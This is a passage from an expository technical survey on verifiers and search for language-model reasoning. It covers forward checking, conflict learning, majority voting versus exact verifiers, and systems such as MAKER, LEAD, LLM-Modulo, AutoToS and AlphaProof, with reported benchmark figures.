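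*More Bang for the Buck* estimates that the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks as k^(−0.12). Doubling the number of attempts therefore reduces that share by only about 8%, and halving it takes more than 300 times as many attempts. For a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the exponent was −0.34, so halving the unsolved share takes about eight times as many attempts. The longer tasks in SWE-bench Lite may well explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks also differ in other ways.

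Measurements from late 2026 show the same pattern on newer tasks. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of geometry problems from 60% to 69%. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models had to find the right point to click on a screen. Coverage with eight attempts was 5 to 11 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer. When that answer was wrong but at least one of the eight attempts was correct, often only one or two were.

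Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. In the geometry experiment, the system's final choice was right about 38% of the time with either 8 or 16 attempts, so the extra coverage barely helped. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes the general point that coverage helps only with a verifier that certifies correct answers, such as a proof checker, and that most tasks have no such verifier.

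### Looking ahead

The solver can shorten the delay between making a mistake and detecting it by working out some of the consequences of each step before going on. Haralick and Elliott (1980), in *Increasing Tree Search Efficiency for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe a method called *forward checking* that takes little computation. The solver keeps a list of safe columns for each later row and rejects a queen as soon as one of the lists becomes empty.

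On the four-queens board, the corner queen leaves columns 3 and 4 open in the second row, 2 and 4 in the third, and 2 and 3 in the fourth. Every row still has an open column, so the solver accepts the corner queen. But placing the second queen in column 3 leaves no open column in the third row, so the solver rejects that placement immediately. Forward checking exposes the mistake one row earlier on each branch.

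*Full look-ahead* also compares the later rows with each other. It would reject the corner queen at once:

- Column 3 in the second row would leave the third row with no safe column, so the solver crosses it out.
- Column 4 is now the only option in the second row, which rules out column 4 in the third.
- Column 2 in the third row would leave the fourth row with no safe column, so the solver crosses that out too, and the third row is empty.

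This kind of chain, where each deduction makes the next one possible, is called *constraint propagation*. It has reduced the delay from 3 or 4 steps to 1 without trying a second queen.

Propagation doesn't turn every conflict check into a prefix oracle. For example, if three countries on a map all border each other and only two colours are left, comparing the countries in pairs reveals no problem, because any two can have different colours, but two colours aren't enough for all three.

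Looking ahead also takes work. Haralick and Elliott compared how the methods found every solution on boards with 4 to 10 queens. Full look-ahead visited the fewest positions, but it made so many comparisons at each one that forward checking took less work overall. They also found that every method improved when the solver always filled the row with the fewest safe columns left. This keeps the number of branches small while a mistake is still undetected.

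A solver can also look ahead by running a short search from each position. Phua and colleagues paired their neural proposer with a conventional solver that explored the consequences of a position and stopped after a set number of contradictions. With propagation alone, the combination solved 31% of the problems. A limit of 10 contradictions raised this to 46%, and a limit of 50 raised it to 79%, but a limit of 100 added only one more percentage point. Most of the dead ends the solver could detect were therefore shallow. They also tried replacing the conventional solver with a trained classifier, but this failed. At some settings the classifier never flagged a dead end, and at others it flagged so many viable positions that the search solved fewer problems.

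### Going back to the right place and remembering why

Once a violation appears, the solver has to decide how far back to go, because the most recent step often isn't the cause. On a six-queens board, suppose the solver has reached (1, 3, 5, 2, 4) and finds no safe column in the sixth row. The first four queens already attack all six columns in that row, so moving the fifth queen can't help.

*Backjumping* uses this information. For each blocked option, the solver notes the earliest queen that blocks it, then returns to the latest queen noted, which here is the fourth. This saves only two checks on such a small board, but the saving can be exponential. If eight unrelated steps with three options each lie between a mistake and its violation, ordinary backtracking may run into the same violation 3^8 = 6,561 times.

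*Conflict learning* goes further and records the reason for the failure. Take again the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) and (not x3 or x1),

which has no solution with x1 = 0, and suppose that it's part of a much longer one. The solver has already set twenty other variables when it tries x1 = 0 and propagation exposes the contradiction. None of the twenty variables contributed to this. The solver therefore adds the rule "x1 must be 1" to the formula and never repeats the mistake, whatever it later does with the other variables. Without the rule, it could rediscover the same contradiction for every combination of the twenty. Recording a whole failed position would be nearly useless, because the search won't meet that exact position again. The rule is valuable because it's short.

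This works well in logic because the solver can trace exactly which earlier choices produced a contradiction. Reasoning in ordinary language has no such record. Suppose a proof wrongly assumes on line 2 that a number is positive and reaches an absurd result on line 9. A line-by-line verifier rejects line 9, but rewriting that line doesn't help because the mistake is on line 2. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study this gap between where an error begins and where it becomes visible. They prove that a verifier that checks only whether the earlier text supports each step can't always find the first place where a problem is detectable. Their method therefore also checks whether each step can support the next, then compares the earlier steps that might have caused the error. It can still mistake a consequence of the error for its origin.

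### Intermediate goals and moves that can be undone

A solver can also limit the delay by dividing the problem into parts with their own checks, as mathematicians do when they prove lemmas. The 30-step problem with three options per step can be divided into six parts of five steps, each with 3^5 = 243 candidates. Even if the verifier judges only finished parts, the solver writes at most 6 × 243 × 5 = 7,290 steps, the same as the bound for L = 5. Without the intermediate checks, there are about 2 × 10^14 candidates.

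Knoblock (1991) proves in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* that solving a problem at several levels of detail can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, and gives a set of assumptions sufficient for this. The example above needs strong assumptions. Someone has to find intermediate goals that lie on the way to a solution, and the solver must be able to reach each one without spoiling the others. If a lemma is true and easy to check but useless for the theorem, it passes its check and the mistake of choosing it stays hidden.

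Some problems can't be divided this way. Korf (1985) observed that all known methods for the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube have to break up parts already in place and restore them later. A verifier that treated each such step as a mistake would reject every solution these methods produce.

The player can reverse every turn of a Rubik's Cube, so the puzzle has no dead ends. A prefix oracle with no limit on the number of moves would therefore accept every position and give no help with the difficult part, which is finding the way to the solved cube. But in the box-pushing game Sokoban, the player can't pull a box back out of a corner, so one push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player notices.

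A program that searches in memory can undo even that push by restoring a saved position, but an agent acting in the world may not be able to undo its actions. A coding agent that breaks a program can return to an earlier version and lose only time, but if it deletes the only copy of a customer database and discovers the mistake ten steps later, it can't recover the data.

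## What must the proposer still get right, and can agreement replace a verifier?

A verifier can reject every wrong step, but the proposer still has to propose the right one. If it never does, even a perfect verifier will reject proposals forever. The D/p bound for search with a prefix oracle accounts for this, because p is the lowest chance, anywhere along the path, that the proposer proposes the right step.

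### One step the proposer can't find

A step with chance p of being right takes 1/p proposals on average, so the worst step can account for most of the proposals a search needs. Suppose a proposer is right 99% of the time on 29 steps of a 30-step problem and one time in a million on the other. The 29 easy steps take about 29 proposals in total, and the hard one takes about a million. The proposer's average accuracy per step is still about 96%, so average accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a search will finish.

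A search with a fixed budget also has to allow for bad luck. If each proposal has probability p of being the right step, the search needs about 4.6/p proposals to have a 99% chance of seeing that step at least once, or about 4,600 when p is one in a thousand.

Retrying also helps only if the proposals vary. Language models have a setting called *temperature* that controls how random their choices are. At temperature zero, a model that gets the same prompt again will usually repeat the step the verifier has just rejected.

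A search can sometimes get around a hard step. If the step has only a few options, the search can try them all and ignore the proposer's preferences, as the chess solver does with its four columns. This doesn't work for a line of a proof, which has far too many possible wordings. If the problem has another solution that avoids the hard step, backtracking can find it.

Or someone can divide the step into smaller ones that the verifier can judge separately, as with the intermediate goals described earlier.

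*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a version of the condition for best-of-N, assuming that the verifier's scores are exact. It compares the proposer with an ideal source of answers. Let u be the share of the ideal source's answers that the proposer produces at least M times more rarely than the ideal source does. If u is at most 1/2, then 2M × ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring best-of-N's average score within u + ε of the ideal source's. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples. A second result shows that the condition is also necessary. For any proposer, some way of scoring answers makes best-of-N fall short because the proposer produces the good answers too rarely.

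### What a vote needs

Many tasks have no exact verifier. A common substitute, called *majority voting* or *self-consistency*, is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent one. The hope is that correct answers will agree often enough to outnumber any particular wrong answer.

For voting to replace a verifier, the right answer has to be more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. With an exact verifier, the search finds the right answer after 3.3 attempts on average. Without one, a vote among a few samples sometimes picks the right answer, but a vote among a thousand almost always picks the wrong one.

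Even when voting works, it takes more samples than checking answers with an exact verifier. In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) let Δ be the gap between the chance of the right answer and that of the most common wrong one. They prove that a vote needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while best-of-N with an exact verifier needs at most on the order of 1/Δ. The 1/Δ bound can be far higher than the number best-of-N actually needs, because an exact verifier rejects wrong answers however common they are. If the right answer has a 50% chance and the most common wrong one 40%, five samples contain a right answer 97% of the time, while a vote needs about 240 samples to be right 95% of the time.

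These figures describe a single question. Over many questions, the chance of a right answer varies, and some questions will have a popular wrong answer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates the failure rate as the number of votes grows, in the worst case where all the wrong answers agree. The rate settles at the share of questions on which the model is wrong more than half the time, plus half of any exact ties. If that is one question in five, no number of votes can bring the failure rate below 20%.

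*Odds Law* (2026) derives the same floor and also measures how reliable agreement among similar voters is. If γ is the correlation between their errors, agreement among n voters is about as reliable as agreement among n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ = 0.1, a hundred voters count as about nine independent voters, and even a million count as no more than ten.

Experiments also show that the success of voting depends on whether most samples are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 32 samples on two sets of arithmetic problems, using only problems where some samples were right and some wrong. When most samples were right, voting chose correctly more than 99% of the time, leaving almost no room for a learned verifier to improve on it, but when most were wrong, voting did no better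 than picking a sample at random.

That second group can be most of a benchmark. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer, compared with a single sample, on 57% of the questions for a Qwen model and 66% for a Llama model. Bahuguna couldn't use the Qwen model's confidence to tell when to trust the vote, because the model was usually almost certain of answers that disagreed with the most common one. Larger models get more of these questions right, so voting should hurt them on fewer, but models of any size can be confidently wrong.

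### Voting on every step

Voting on finished answers doesn't stop errors from compounding, because each sample still has to get every step right. Voting on each step can stop a mistake before later steps build on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAKER, a system that votes on each step. Each model call handles a single step and receives only the instructions, the current position and the previous move. The model returns its next move and the resulting position, which becomes input for the next step.

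MAKER samples several answers to the same step and accepts the first one to lead every other answer by k votes. Voting on an easy step ends after k votes but takes longer when the answers disagree.

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula. Suppose it comes up with probability p and a single rival comes up otherwise. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap all the right votes with the wrong ones. In the swapped sequence the rival wins. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. The same is true of every winning sequence, so the right answer wins with probability

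p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For example, let p = 0.9 and suppose the task has a million steps. Without voting, the chance of getting every step right is effectively zero. The odds of a right vote are 9 to 1, so requiring a lead of k votes makes the odds of getting the step right 9^k to 1. The whole task then succeeds about 15% of the time at k = 6, about 81% at k = 7, and about 98% at k = 8. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about nine times rarer, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for about the same chance of success.

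A step takes about k / (2p − 1) samples on average, or 10 at k = 8. The table compares voting with an exact verifier that accepts only the right step. The voting columns show what is needed for at least a 97% chance of finishing a million steps.

| Chance p of the right step | Proposals per step with an exact verifier | Lead k needed in a vote | Samples per step in a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
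| 0.99 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 43 | 215 |
| 0.5 | 2 | No lead is enough | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | No lead is enough | – |

With a proposer that is nearly always right, voting is a cheap replacement for a verifier. It becomes expensive as p falls towards a half and stops working there, while an exact verifier hardly notices the difference. (The formula assumes that all the wrong votes go to one rival. If they scatter, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.)

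The calculation also explains why MAKER uses such small steps. Two samples support each other only if they match exactly. When each call has to produce m steps, the chance that it gets the first m − 1 right is p^(m−1), and Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of the whole task grows by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.9, the task costs about 2.6 times as much with ten steps per call as with one, and about 34,000 times as much with a hundred.

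### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The researchers first estimated each candidate's error rate on a sample of steps and used it to project the cost of the full run. GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost of OpenAI's commercial models, by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

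They required a lead of three votes, so the run took more than three million calls. The model's error rate on its shorter responses was roughly one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, the formula gives a 35% chance of finishing with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. Nearly all the steps were settled after the first few votes.

One step, number 10,241, took 18. A peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from the bottom up. The wrong samples took 14, the first number in the list, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They then wrote the new position in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers. The right answer won, and samples drawn afterwards increased its lead. But the million-step run had depended on a step where the model kept making the same mistake, and nothing about that step looked unusual. A rule checker a few lines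 long would have rejected both wrong answers, because disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2.

MAKER did contain a small verifier. It discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, which Meyerson and colleagues call *red-flagging*. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misjudged which disks it could move, then kept contradicting itself until it hit the length limit. The format check also required every disk from 1 to 20 to appear exactly once in the new position, so it could catch a lost or duplicated disk. Red-flagging changed the average error rate only a little, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to choose the wrong answer.

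The result shows reliable execution more than planning. The prompt gave the model the full strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could do the same, and they chose the puzzle to find out how far a model could go without a mistake. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, also describes it as executing a known plan.

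The condition for voting is much harder to meet when a solver has to find the plan. The first useful idea for a proof may come up once in a hundred attempts, and the other 99 may be more obvious ideas that fail. A vote would reject the useful idea, but an exact verifier would find it after about a hundred proposals. Votes for ideas are also hard to count because two people can describe the same approach in different words.

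Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with long multiplication. In a second system, some model calls proposed ways to split a problem in two and others voted on the proposals, so the plan no longer came from the prompt. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But schoolchildren learn how to split a multiplication, so a good plan was probably among the model's most common suggestions.

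### Steps that the model gets wrong every time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on a puzzle with far fewer moves, and it failed. In Checkers Jumping, n red checkers stand at the left end of a row and n blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places. Each checker moves only forward, either into the empty cell next to it or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As with the Hanoi run, the prompt included the strategy.

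On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step Pushkin and Abbé measured. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors at most steps but was wrong more than half the time at a few, which they call *hard steps*. Taking more votes at these steps doesn't help, because it makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Their own method, LEAD, begins with a vote on the next step and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict moves it has already made and counts the disputed move in each remaining prediction as a vote, until one answer leads by three.

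Each entry in the table is the share of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle. The voting column uses MAKER's rule with a lead of three, without red-flagging.

| Model | n | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
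| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15 and nearly all at n = 16. The failures come from a step that GPT-5.2 consistently gets wrong, which only some sizes contain. If length were the cause, the success rate would fall steadily as n grew. LEAD usually did better than voting, though not for Qwen at n = 14.

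In LEAD, looking ahead helps by giving the model another way to arrive at the same step, whereas in a constraint solver it exposes a contradiction earlier. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, the model was right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The extra predictions can therefore bring the right answer's share back above half, where a vote works again. With an exact verifier, they would have been unnecessary, because a model that is right half the time needs only two proposals on average to produce the right step.

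LEAD also takes much more computation than voting. For o4-mini at n = 13, a run used about 7 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it used about 44 million, compared with 2 million. LEAD looks ahead only when the first samples disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, LEAD accepts it.

Most of the errors came from writing down the new position, and few from choosing the wrong move. At its two hardest steps for n = 13, o4-mini mainly failed by leaving one checker out of a long row of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. A program that counts the checkers would reject either board, much as MAKER's format check rejects a position with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging can catch systematic errors when the model is confident, and that seems right for flags based on length or messy formatting. But a count doesn't depend on the model's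 confidence, so it would probably have fixed many of these failures without any lookahead, provided the model sometimes wrote the right board.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible explanation for such slips. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier tokens matter, add up when the input contains many similar tokens. Once the total passes a threshold, the output is wrong. On eight repetitive tasks, including the Towers of Hanoi, a formula based on this idea mostly fitted the accuracy of three reasoning models well, while the formula for independent errors did not. They would expect trouble with an input like a long row of identical checkers. In their model the error also depends on the input, which would explain why repeating a prompt so often produces the same mistake. Meyerson and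 colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes for this reason, though they didn't need to in their run.

### Asking different models

A more thorough change is to ask another model. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested struggled with mostly different steps of the same puzzle, and they suggest combining models. If one model drops a checker at move 60 and another does so at move 90, adding a third that makes neither mistake gives the correct answer a majority at both moves.

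Whether agreement can replace a verifier depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions and then voted. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Different models miscount a row of checkers in different places, but they can all misread a law in the same plausible way. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so models are more likely to agree on one.

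On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote often failed to pick its answer.

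## What have exact verifiers achieved with language models?

With an exact verifier, only one of many attempts needs to be right, even if a wrong answer comes up more often. Researchers have paired language models with exact verifiers for puzzles, schedules, plans and formal proofs. The gains are often large, but they depend heavily on the proposer and on how early the checking happens.

### The same proposer with different verifiers

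Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, gave GPT-4 the same problems several times and changed only what judged its answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the scores are history, but the experiment separates the two roles cleanly. It used 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
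- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld poses the same planning problems in meaningless words. One action has the name "succumb" and works only if "pain" is true.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it found fault, it tried again, with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In the next condition, an exact program judged the answers and reported either only that an answer was wrong or also what the first error was. In the last condition, GPT-4 received no feedback, and the original prompt was repeated until the program accepted an answer or the tries ran out.

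| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Exact verifier, "wrong" only | Exact verifier, first error | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries | Vote among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% | 4% |

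Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. When it coloured a network correctly on the first try, it almost always discarded that answer and ended with a worse one. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have scored 76%. Self-critique helped in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 wrongly rejected only 15% of the correct plans and wrongly accepted 19% of the bad ones.

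GPT-4's reasons were often no better than its verdicts. When it criticised colourings, it cited links that weren't in the network. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equals 24 but still marked it wrong.

An exact verdict raised every score, and resampling the same prompt kept most of the gain. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 repeats did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback, and each repeat took fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their Blocksworld scores fit this less well, since naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh tries reached only 72%. With 100 problems per task, luck could explain a gap of three or four points, but not one of 27. An error message that identifies the failing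 action probably makes a plan much easier to repair.

The exact verifier helped little on Mystery Blocksworld, where no condition exceeded 14%. GPT-4 rarely wrote a valid plan in that vocabulary, so the verifier had few to accept.

### Panels of critics

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a general design for such systems, which they call LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a complete plan, and a panel of verifiers checks it, each for a different kind of fault. If any verifier finds a fault, a controller combines the reported faults into a new prompt and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that every verifier accepts, so its answers are as reliable as the verifiers. It returns an answer only if the model eventually generates a plan that passes every check.

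*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four scheduling tasks. The table shows how many problems each model solved with a single answer and with up to ten rounds of checking.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 3% → 15% | 8% → 24% | 4% → 25% |
| Trips through several cities | 6% → 12% | 3% → 40% | 39% → 47% |
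| Meetings with friends | 33% → 52% | 49% → 60% | 57% → 70% |
| Calendar appointments | 37% → 62% | 56% → 83% | 73% → 89% |

For a trip, one verifier checked the length of each stay, another checked that the flights existed, and a third checked that the traveller was in the right city for each event. Gundawar and colleagues took these verifiers from the benchmarks' own marking code. The models therefore had ten attempts at an exam, with the marker pointing out mistakes in between. That is a fair picture of a real booking system, which does have the flight list, but not of a task where nobody has written the marking code. (GPT-4 Turbo could write the verifiers almost as well, after small repairs to the code.)

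The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the objections in the prompt had to supply the variety that random sampling supplied in the GPT-4 experiment.

Long trips remained hard. Of 200 trips through ten cities, checking raised the number GPT-4o solved from 0 to 6 and the number Claude solved from 8 to 15. The verifiers checked only complete itineraries, so a ten-city plan could go wrong in many places before it was checked. The guarantee also covers only what the verifiers test. The goal of the meeting task is to meet as many friends as possible, but its verifier checks only that each planned meeting is feasible.

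### The claim that language models can't plan

Kambhampati and colleagues also made the stronger claim that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. With no worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 213 of 600 Blocksworld problems but none of the 600 Mystery versions, which disguise the names in the problem. Changing the names makes no difference to a conventional planner, so they took the drop as a sign that the models were retrieving familiar plans rather than constructing new ones. They also argued that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning.

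Reasoning models have made the claim about planning outdated. A year later, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* reported that models had found valid plans of several hundred steps. The constant-time argument applies to a single token, but a reasoning model can write many more tokens for a harder problem.

The case for an external verifier has held up better. The performance of the models in *SokoBench* still degraded beyond about 25 moves, and a confidently stated plan that fails at move 60 reads much like one that works. A plan checker can tell them apart by carrying out the moves in order, which takes almost no computation compared with running the model.

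### Letting the model write the rules

A model that is unreliable at choosing moves may still be able to write down the rules of the game. Two short functions are enough to describe many search problems. A *successor function* takes a position and lists every position one legal move away, and a *goal test* checks whether a position is a solution. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoToS, a system in which a language model writes both functions in Python. An ordinary search program then uses them to solve any number of problems of that kind without calling the model again.

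The verifier now checks code instead of moves:

1. The model writes the two functions.
2. Tests run the goal test on positions with known answers. In the Game of 24, a single remaining 24 is a solution, but a 24 with a 1 left over is not.
3. A trial search runs the successor function on a few sample problems. It reports functions that run for more than a second or damage their input. It can also apply a simple rule check, such as that each move in the Game of 24 leaves one number fewer.
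4. Further tests compare the function's moves with known legal moves and report any that are missing.

When a test fails, the model receives the failing example and rewrites the function. With all the tests and the simple rule checks, code from GPT-4o solved every test problem in the Game of 24, Blocksworld, small crosswords and a set of logic questions, in all five trials. In Sokoban it solved 93% on average. Each type of problem took between 2 and 6 model calls on average, and the minimum is 2. The smaller GPT-4o mini gained more from the tests. In the Game of 24, its first attempt solved 26% of the puzzles on average, and its final code solved all of them.

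GPT-4, with an exact verifier, solved at most 42 of 100 puzzles from the same collection. The difference is not very surprising, because these puzzles are hard only for a proposer that guesses whole solutions. Four numbers allow at most 36 first moves, 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 3,888 lines of play, and a computer can try all of them in a moment.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is right. One Llama model wrote Sokoban rules that checked for walls but not for other boxes, so the player could push one box into another. This code passed the ordinary tests but solved none of the puzzles correctly. A simple check that the player and all the boxes stand on different squares would have exposed the bug at the first faulty position. In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that didn't require the robot arm to be empty before it picked up a block, so the block already in the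 arm vanished. Because of such bugs, Cao and colleagues also validated every solution separately.

AutoToS solves the problem of wrong steps but doesn't make deep solutions easier to find, because its search is blind. The successor function lists every legal move without indicating which are promising, so the work can grow as b^D. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out large problems, and a fast conventional planner could solve each of their 11 Sokoban puzzles by blind search in under five seconds.

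### Proposing and checking the steps of a proof

In mathematics, a program cannot list every move, because the next line of a proof can be almost anything. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses a neural network to propose a few lines at a time. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in detail. AlphaProof works in Lean, the proof language used in the grammar-checking work. A person or program builds a Lean proof with *tactics*, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean either carries out the tactic and shows the remaining goals or reports an error.

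The network has 3 billion parameters and outputs a list of suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps are left. The estimate acts as a learned verifier. Both outputs guide a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the estimate instead of continuing each proof attempt to the end. Whenever the search reaches a new position, the network suggests six tactics and Lean runs them. The search discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same position.

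At each position s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here N(s) is the number of visits to all the tactics at that position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to this tactic, and π is the probability the network assigns to it. The factor c(s) sets the weight of exploration. Q equals 0.99^(n − 1), where n is the estimated number of steps left, so Q is 0.91 for a tactic with 10 steps left and 0.37 for one with 100. The second term is large for tactics the search has rarely tried, so a poor early estimate doesn't permanently rule out a tactic.

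In their supplement, Hubert and colleagues list τ as 200, which flattens the network's probabilities almost completely. A tactic with a probability of one in a thousand keeps 97% of the weight of a certain one. The probabilities therefore matter mainly in determining which six tactics enter the tree. If the right one isn't among them, the search samples six more only after visiting that position about 2,150 times. AlphaProof can thus find a step to which the network gives a low probability, but it may need much more search to do so.

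Lean is exact, but it isn't a prefix oracle. Suppose the goal is to prove that a whole number n is either even or odd. One legal tactic commits the proof to the first alternative, leaving the goal of proving that n is even. Lean accepts the tactic, although the new goal is false whenever n is odd. For unfinished proofs, Lean works as a conflict check, and the network's estimate is the only advance warning that a legal step leads to a dead end.

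If that estimate is wrong, it can waste computation or prevent the search from finding a proof that exists. Even a badly wrong estimate can't cause a false proof to be accepted, because the standard Lean program separately checks every finished proof and accepts it only if the whole argument holds.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof starts with the part it estimates to be hardest, because if any part is unprovable, proving the others is useless. A chess-puzzle solver benefits similarly from first filling the row with the fewest safe columns.

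### Moving foresight into the proposer

AlphaProof improves by learning from the proofs it finds. The developers used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations missed the intended meaning, but a wrong translation still gives AlphaProof a definite statement to prove or disprove. The developers train AlphaProof on the positions and tactics from proofs that Lean confirms, and discard failed attempts.

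Training on finished proofs gives the network information that no single step contains. The first tactic of a 20-step proof enters the training data only because the other 19 steps worked out. Illegal tactics never enter the data, and neither does the legal tactic that commits to "n is even", because no finished proof uses it. A network that learns to imitate finished proofs will start to avoid dead ends before the search has explored them. The same proofs also train the estimate of the remaining steps, since each position in a finished proof is a known number of steps from the end.

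Better foresight in the proposer helps most when the verifier provides little information about whether a partial proof can be completed. If training raises the per-step chance p from 0.5 to 0.9, then by the p^D formula the chance of writing a 20-step proof without search rises from about one in a million to 12%. With a prefix oracle, the same improvement would only reduce the expected number of proposals from 40 to 22.

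Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the network from different stages of training. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 rounds of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. All the versions used the same search procedure and verifier, so the improvement must have come from the network. The main training took the equivalent of running one of Google's TPU chips for about 80,000 days, and translating the problems took another 100,000.

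AlphaProof can learn only from problems that its search already solves, so training gives the most weight to problems it solves only some of the time. Problems it never solves get a tenth of that weight, and problems it has mastered get a thousandth. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the developers generate hundreds of thousands of variants of a single very hard problem, such as simpler cases and possible lemmas, and train a copy of the network on them.

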